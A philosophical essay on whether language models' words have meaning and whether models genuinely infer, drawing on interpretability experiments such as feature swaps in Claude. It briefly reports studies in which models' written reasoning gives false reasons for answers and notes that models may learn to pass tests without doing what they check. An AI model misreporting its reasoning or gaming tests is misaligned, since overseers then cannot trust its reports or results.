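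Researchers can also look for misrepresentation. When a network wrongly prints a plural verb, they can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural, and whether changing the network's internal state to "singular" corrects the verb. This helps to locate the error. But we can call it an error only because we already know what the state is supposed to track, which the experiment doesn't establish.

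Whether a subject is plural is a fact about the text, and Peano isn't part of any text. A study of the board game Othello comes closer to showing a link with something outside the text. Researchers trained a network only on written records of moves, then read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" a piece, the network's next move was legal on the altered board. So training on a record can produce states that correspond to something the record never shows directly. Later studies suggest that this network relies on many local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than a single consistent model of the board. Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit such correspondences with the real world.

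### Copying words and inventing names

Lederman and Mahowald want to explain how a model's text could be meaningful without attributing mental states to the model. They begin with a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. If it prints "Peano", the name refers to Peano, just as a photocopy of the name would. If it happens to print "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", each word is a meaningful copy, but they judge that the whole string is not, because the process doesn't connect the words as an author would have.

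A slightly better program takes a sentence that someone has written and replaces the name in it. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Peano was born in 1564". This new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it before, but it has a meaning because the program kept the structure of a meaningful sentence.

A language model must preserve more than words and grammar for its new sentences to have meaning, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it must also preserve intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. On this view, a model's new sentences have derived meaning because both their words and their intelligibility come from human writing.

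This works less well for names the model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and use the name to state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before.

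Lederman and Mahowald think that "Marion Starlight" would still have referred to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same instructions, so on their view the name's reference doesn't depend on the user's intentions. They also deny that a sentence formed by the wind in sand means anything, even though a reader can understand it, so a reader's understanding wouldn't be enough to give the name its reference either.

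They conclude that the case is some evidence that the model has intentions. They rely on a view close to Dennett's, that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. A model with intentions could give a name a new meaning. But "Marion Starlight" could also get its reference from the descriptions around it. Their words have inherited meanings, which together may pick out Robespierre well enough to fix the reference.

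### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's words, including "Peano", are meaningless. On their view, a string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes, and language models have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. They expect us to agree that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

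The same goes for words that aren't obviously ambiguous. "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear or a car, depending on which kind of English the speaker is using. In principle, any string of letters could belong to endlessly many languages, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's attitudes are always needed to connect it with one of them. The speaker also needs some reason to expect her audience to understand her, so she can't mean whatever she likes.

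They don't think that people consciously form such intentions every time they speak. A person who knows both meanings of "bat" has two concepts, and what she means depends on which one is in the belief that leads her to speak. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without the complicated intentions that Grice described. This is Leighton's best-known kind of counterexample, but it is less effective against their view because the child may still have a thought about the cookie that explains what she says.

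Leighton also argues that people's intentions are often present even if the model has none. If a woman asks a model for an email about Peano, then reads it and sends it, the words can mean what she intends by them. This seems right about the email, but it doesn't explain the meaning of text that nobody has read yet.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's text has only "ersatz meaning", which readers give it by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. If a reader asks whether any mammals can fly and the model prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal", she will assume that "bat" means the animal, because otherwise the answer would be useless. She can learn something true this way, although in their view the sentence had no meaning until she supplied one.

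The weakest point in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument may be their own case of Sita, who repeats a remark about a bat that she overheard and only half understood. Her report has a definite meaning, so whoever produces a word doesn't always need to have the relevant concept in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita defers to the first speaker, and that such cases are rare among people. But they may be the usual case for models. The dispute then depends on whether deferring requires an intention or only a suitable causal link, which the bat cases alone don't settle.

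### Is there only one vector for "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise depends partly on how models process text. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment, so no internal state of the model could determine which it means.

This is true only of the vector that enters the network, because attention makes later vectors depend on the surrounding words. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a network represents differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Likewise, "Peano" will have different internal vectors after "my aardvark" and after "the Italian mathematician". So "Muhammad" need not refer to the boxer every time it is used.

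Attention also connects pronouns with the nouns they stand for. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a network can use the context to connect "it" with "class". Hattiangadi and Schoubye use similar sentences to argue that only a speaker's intention could determine what a pronoun refers to.

Differences between vectors matter little unless the network uses them. The experiments on singular and plural subjects show that networks use information about context to choose words, at least for grammar. They don't show this for the two senses of "bat", though it is hard to see how a model could keep writing about wings and caves without using some such difference.

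Their other technical points are weaker than they look. Software may split "Peano" into pieces that mean nothing separately, but later layers can combine the pieces, much as a reader combines letters. Nothing within a network identifies whether its vectors encode words or amino acids, but the same is true of a nerve cell and its signals. Their claim that models only ever learn to predict tokens from a dataset leaves out training that rewards whole answers for being accurate or for solving a problem.

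Part of the argument still holds. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with nothing before it, the context doesn't favour either sense, and there may be no fact about which kind of bat it means. Sita would have had a belief about one kind or the other. More importantly, having separate vectors for the two senses of "bat" doesn't connect either vector with bats. Even if the later vectors kept the senses apart as well as Sita's two concepts do, it would remain an open question what the vectors are about.

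### Would the same weights mean the same thing?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but completely different meanings. In English*, "Peano" might be the name of a river, and a sentence that is about arithmetic in English might mean that the river has flooded. If speakers of English* had written exactly the same strings of characters as we have, a network trained on their texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours and give the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns that accompany meaning, not to meaning itself.

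The two networks' words could still have different meanings. On a theory that appeals to causal history, the first network's "Peano" refers to a mathematician and the second's to a river. People can differ in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen cite the planet with a look-alike for water, where people could draw the same inferences as we do and still use "water" for their own substance. The case of English* shows that weights alone don't determine reference. Kripke and Putnam would expect this, but it is a much greater problem for anyone who thinks a model's internal structure is enough.

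Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the case against Lederman and Mahowald, who require that a model be sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text. Exchanging one language for the other changes what the texts mean, but the texts in English* are still fully intelligible to the people who wrote them.

A better example would be a vast collection of the same strings that the wind had formed by chance. A network trained on it would still print "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", though no author had ever meant anything by those words. This shows that a model can't tell intelligible text from a perfect accidental imitation, but a photocopier can't either. It would make the same marks from a page of English, a page of English* or a photograph of the ants' trail. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies of a book have the book's meaning, so they can't require a model to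 detect the difference unless they require the same of a photocopier.

They can still argue that a photocopier preserves a whole text, whereas a model puts words together in new ways. That is a good reason to doubt that every new sentence inherits a meaning, but a weaker reason to doubt that the name "Peano" does.

### Images, tools and tasks

When the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared, Mollo and Millière wrote that since the first version in 2023, models had become more multimodal, developers had given them tools more often, and the later stages of training had become more important. These changes affect the routes to reference differently.

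A model that processes pictures may still lack what the octopus lacked. Developers can train a network to predict which captions go with which images, but this rewards it for learning what occurs together, as pretraining on text does. If an archive had labelled a portrait of Gödel "Peano", the network would learn the wrong match and be rewarded for it. Mollo and Millière therefore hold that images are not sufficient for reference. Luke's case suggests that they are not necessary either, since he has never seen a picture of Peano.

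A tool gives a model a causal connection with something at the time it answers. A model that searches an archive can correct a wrong date of birth for Peano, but since Peano is dead, the search connects his name only with more records of him. If a model creates a file on a computer, names it, reopens it and finds a mistake in it, the model's use of the name depends on the present state of the file and not only on what people have written.

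Training on tasks can also reward a model for results that no grader has to judge, such as writing a program that runs correctly. The model's internal states can then gain influence because they track what the program does. This partly answers the worry that a model learns only to agree with its graders. But people still choose the tests, and a model may learn to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check.

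So a single model's words may get their meaning in different ways. Its use of "Peano" depends on a long history of human use and would probably mean nothing without it. The case for original meaning is stronger when the model names a file it has just made, checked and corrected, provided that training gave the states behind the name the function of keeping track of such things.

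## Whether language models draw inferences or only produce their form

A language model's words could refer to people and cities even if the model never drew a conclusion about them. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it prints "Austin". This answer follows from the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Whether the model inferred it depends on what inferring requires, and people who disagree about this often have different standards.

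On the easiest standard, a model infers if it produces conclusions that follow from the premises, however it arrives at them. A harder standard requires a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas to reach "Austin" through internal states that stand for the premises. Such states might be present without affecting the answer, so a third standard requires that changing them changes the conclusion. If we replaced Texas with California inside the network, the model should answer "Sacramento". On the most demanding standard, the model must be able to defend its answer when challenged, as a person can, and must withdraw it if it learns that the question was about Dallas, Oregon.

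A person can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. A woman who guessed "Austin" might defend the answer well afterwards, and someone who worked it out might immediately forget how she did it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The best evidence that models produce valid conclusions comes from mathematics, where people can check a proof without trusting its author, though checking can be slow. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that specialists had set for the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

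That August, OpenAI released results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An unreleased version of its model Astra had found the arguments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a proof checker test every step. Quartz (2026) reports that the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof, appears nowhere in the files. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics.

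A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the definitions in a file, but someone who knows the problem still has to read those definitions to confirm that they express what mathematicians had been trying to solve. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had attempted without success.

A system could not find long proofs without reasoning, just by trying steps at random and keeping whatever the checker accepts. A proof of 50 steps, with 20 possible moves at each, has about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. So something in the model must favour moves that lead towards a proof.

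This shows that the model is sensitive to something correlated with validity, but it doesn't show what. A proof is valid because of its form, whatever its symbols mean, so a system could get further in mathematics than in any other subject without its states being about anything. Failure wouldn't prove that the model isn't inferring, because people who commit fallacies are still inferring.

### From Dallas to Austin

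Researchers have to look inside a model to learn how it reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

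Single units in a network are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network with 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. They then traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favour the word "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut that worked alongside these two steps.

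Because the substitute copies the original imperfectly, the researchers tested the result by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that favour saying a capital, Claude produced words that weren't capitals. To find the features for California, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

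When the man tripped over a wet umbrella and hit his head, his belief about the umbrellas caused his belief about the rain. But he would have formed the same belief about the rain if he had tripped over a dry umbrella and hit his head just as hard. In Claude, by contrast, changing the internal state that stood for Texas led to the answer that the changed state supports. The content that researchers assign to the state therefore predicts its effects, as we would expect if the network were inferring one fact from another.

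Lindsey and colleagues call such cases existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The Dallas experiment shows that a model can reach a conclusion in two steps, but not how often models do so.

### Spiders, ants and other swaps

A later study tried the same kind of intervention on many more prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either at once or later on. If *h* is the network's activity at a middle layer and *h*_final its activity at the last layer, they calculated

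J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

over a thousand sample texts. The derivative measures how far a small change in *h* would alter the final activity, from which the network calculates its next word. Averaging over many texts picks out the effects that a state tends to have in general. The method gives each single-token word its own direction in the network's activity, and researchers can exchange one word's direction for another's while leaving the rest alone.

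One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

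Exchanging the animals had to happen earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This supports the view that the network identifies the animal before it settles on the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals simply brought in the new answer, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

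Another experiment tested whether a model could use one state in several inferences. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and in this example each answer changed to suit China. This is some evidence for the claim in Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a model's states get meaning from how they relate to one another. A state that leads to Paris, French and Europe has part of the role that the concept of France has in our thinking.

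But the results were weaker for countries, months, animals and number words, where 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often with number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or the method fails to find the states the model uses. Until researchers know which, a failed swap is poor evidence that the model didn't draw an inference.

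These states also have less control over the model than a belief seems to have over a person. When researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author in that language, it answered "Gabriel García Márquez". After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", it answered "Victor Hugo". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. People can be divided in similar ways, as blindsight shows. Still, if we say that the swap made the model "believe" the passage was French, we have to add that this belief affected its answers to questions but not its writing.

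Both studies examined Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model but doesn't check the percentages.

### Is "Texas" a premise?

Inference leads from premises to conclusions, and a premise is a whole proposition, such as that Dallas is in Texas, rather than a single concept, such as "Texas". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers need to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions, because knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify the proposition it represents. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

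Perhaps the premise lies in the connection between the two sets of features. We believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode lasting beliefs like this one, while its passing activity would encode its current judgments. On this view, the weights connecting the Dallas features to the Texas features could amount to a belief that Dallas is in Texas. An inferentialist might not need the extra premise. The step from Dallas to Texas might be like Brandom's inference from "west" to "east", though the Dallas step depends more on geography than on what the words mean.

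An experiment that Chalmers describes gives some reason to doubt that these connections amount to ordinary beliefs. Researchers found the part of the model GPT-J that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then altered that part so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, which is a sensible conclusion if the tower is there. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences.

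Feng and colleagues came closer to finding whole propositions. They trained probes to detect names and countries in a network's activity, and another probe to detect which name the network had bound to which country. By combining the probes' outputs, they could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, not just the presence of "Greg" and "Italy". The method worked only for a few kinds of fact that the researchers chose beforehand.

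### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that record all of a model's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. He calls this thought logging. A chess-playing system's log might list its goal of winning, the probability of 0.8 it gives to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and then its new goal of moving the queen there.

The idea comes from David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believed, wanted and meant. Nobody has known that much about a person, but engineers can know nearly everything about a network's weights and activity. To infer beliefs from those facts, we also need a theory of content. Chalmers thinks the most promising theories combine the information a state carries with the way the system uses it. The Eiffel Tower experiment relied almost entirely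 on use, because researchers identified the state by its effects on later words. Probes rely on information, so researchers often combine them with swaps.

Existing methods are much better at finding concepts than attitudes. A feature for earthquakes might be active because a system believes an earthquake has happened, is supposing that one has, or wants to cause one. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals or probabilities, and he expects the whole project to take decades.

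He also proposes a "reason log", which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier had a substantial role in forming the later. This is too broad as an account of inference, because it would link the cheerful and gloomy thoughts of Boghossian's depressive, though he didn't infer one from the other. The log could leave out links between thoughts that don't support each other, but it would still link the thoughts of the man who hit his head because of a wet umbrella. To exclude that link, it would have to record how each thought led to the next, and we would then need to know which of these ways count as reasoning.

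Chalmers lets his log include what he calls generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, could have the "goal" that the room be at 70 degrees. Researchers can therefore start work without first settling whether models think. For the same reason, even a complete log of generalised attitudes wouldn't establish that a model believes its premises. Chalmers treats the search for genuine mental states as a further project.

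### Are the written steps the real ones?

Many recent models write out reasoning traces, but the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that models' written reasoning often gives false reasons for their answers. He adds that this reasoning probably leaves out a good deal as well.

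Gurnee and colleagues give an example of a model reasoning without showing any sign of it in its text. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on working out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly" the direction for "nine" became active in the middle layers, and then the direction for "seven" became active in later layers.

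Even so, written steps can help a model reach its answer. The researchers disabled the ten most active word directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 then did badly at school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly, but much less badly when it could write out the steps. The researchers think this is because the network doesn't have to hold an intermediate result internally once it is written down. Here the written steps resemble a child's long division on paper, where the figures are part of the calculation and not a report on it.

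A description that a model gives of its reasoning after answering can't have helped to produce the answer. In August, OpenAI released a narration of the model's thinking with each of its ten mathematical results. The proofs may be valid even if the narrations are wrong about how the model found them.

There is some evidence that what a model could say overlaps with what guides its answers. In a test on 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues split each internal state into a part that matched directions they had linked to words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and disabling the states that the training had created largely reversed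 the improvement. Training a model to give certain reasons can therefore change what it does. This makes it less likely that its reasons are always made up afterwards, though it doesn't show that any particular explanation is true.

### What theories of inference ask for

Every theory of inference that philosophers defend requires more than valid conclusions. The swapping experiments are most informative for theories that define inference by the kind of causal process behind it, because these theories require a process that works the same way whatever the premises are about. Exchanging France for China tests this directly. The mixed results suggest that current models have such processes only for some subjects, or that researchers can find them only for some.

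Wright requires that a thinker accept a conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises. If a model accepts anything, the swaps are good evidence that it sometimes accepts one thing because it accepts another. But they don't show whether the model's states are acceptances or merely make certain words likely.

Broome also requires that the step seem right to the reasoner and that the reasoner be ready to correct it. Models often check a sum in their written reasoning and change the answer, which looks like the disposition he describes. Researchers could test whether the check affected the answer by altering the check and seeing whether the answer changed, as they did with Texas and California.

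Boghossian's taking condition is the hardest to test. He suspects that following a rule is something basic that we can't analyse, and if he is right, it is unclear what finding inside a network would count for or against its meeting the condition. The sceptic about "plus" can also object that any number of successful swaps fits more than one rule, though the same is true of any number of observations of a person.

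### Answering for a conclusion

For Brandom, reasoning also involves taking on commitments that other people can challenge. Several philosophers who follow him argue that a language model can't do this, however good its answers are. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta, 2026) defends an article that reaches this conclusion. The article distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. A child learns to speak among people who treat what she says as right or wrong and hold her to it. According to the article, a model acquires only statistical patterns in the use of words and only simulates making assertions.

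Sambrotta considers two objections to this. The first is that a chatbot might make assertions on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does. He replies that usually no identifiable person or body has taken responsibility for what it produces. The second is that a chatbot might be like a small child who has only partly mastered assertion. He replies that the child is partly responsive to the right norms, whereas the model responds to norms of another kind, about which words go together. He compares talking to a chatbot to a game of make-believe, in which we treat its output as if someone had asserted it.

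Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, see a much better fit between Brandom's theory and language models. Theories that start from a speaker's intentions face the question of whether models have any. Brandom starts from public norms, so Arai and Tsugawa think that his theory can apply to models without an answer to that question. They find these norms partly in the training that uses human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and a separate network learns to give each answer a score *r* by making this quantity small:

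loss = −ln σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_other)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Engineers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The formula records which answer people preferred, but not why. They may have preferred it because its conclusion followed or because it was polite. So this training doesn't by itself make the model answerable for its inferences, and Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's theory and how models work. But Sambrotta's description seems wrong too. Rewards go to whole answers, and engineers can make a reward depend on whether an answer is correct. Correctness is more than a pattern of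 which words go together. If models lack something that children have, it is more likely the standing of someone who has made a commitment than sensitivity to what follows from what.

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position between these. In *Computation and its Connotations*, a review on his blog deontologistics, he argues that language models learn what a word implies together with what it merely brings to mind. "That's strange" and "that's queer" may support nearly the same inferences, but they lead a conversation in different directions. He thinks that learning both kinds of connection together makes models better at keeping up a style than at being consistent. He speculates that training models to reason, especially with rewards for answers that people can verify, begins to separate implication from association. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this view, but they fit other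 explanations as well.

In another post, Wolfendale compares a model's output to a rumour, which we can question and trace to its sources even if no single person intended it. Belshaw takes the title of *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* from Wolfendale's verdict. Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta cites it for the suggestion that a system could have conceptual understanding without the kind of awareness animals have.

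Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried to test whether a model keeps its commitments. He listed the commitments in one short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then had the model restate its position in morally loaded terms, and told it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but in his judgement it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model can't support a general conclusion, and Muhammad concludes only that models' explanations are tools people use in reasoning, and that models are not yet clearly participants in it.

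Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would say that no such test could settle the matter. On his view, to make a commitment is to occupy a position among people who can challenge you, penalise you and stop relying on your word. Evidence that a model can report its own internal states doesn't show that it makes commitments, because it shows only that one state causes another. Making models more capable would not change this. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position.

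This protects the claim from counterexamples but makes it harder to justify treating children and machines differently. We give children this standing gradually, as they become able to keep track of what they have said and to change their minds for reasons. If those abilities justify treating a child as answerable, then evidence of similar abilities in a machine is some reason to treat the machine the same way, even if it isn't enough. If nothing justifies it, the child and the machine differ only in how people have decided to treat them.

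Inferring, as opposed to asserting, also probably does not require being answerable to anyone. A walker who concludes from smoke that there is a fire has inferred it even if she never tells anyone. Brandom can say that she learned to reason among people who held her to what she said, but that is only a claim about how she became able to infer.

Fenoglio's emphasis on consequences does point to a real difference between models and people. When a user shows a model its mistake and the model withdraws its answer, its weights stay the same, so it may give the next person the same wrong answer unless other software has stored the correction. Others would soon stop believing a person who did this. A model that remembered its withdrawals and acted on them in later conversations would be more like a person in this respect, and engineers could build one without settling whether anyone should hold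 it responsible.
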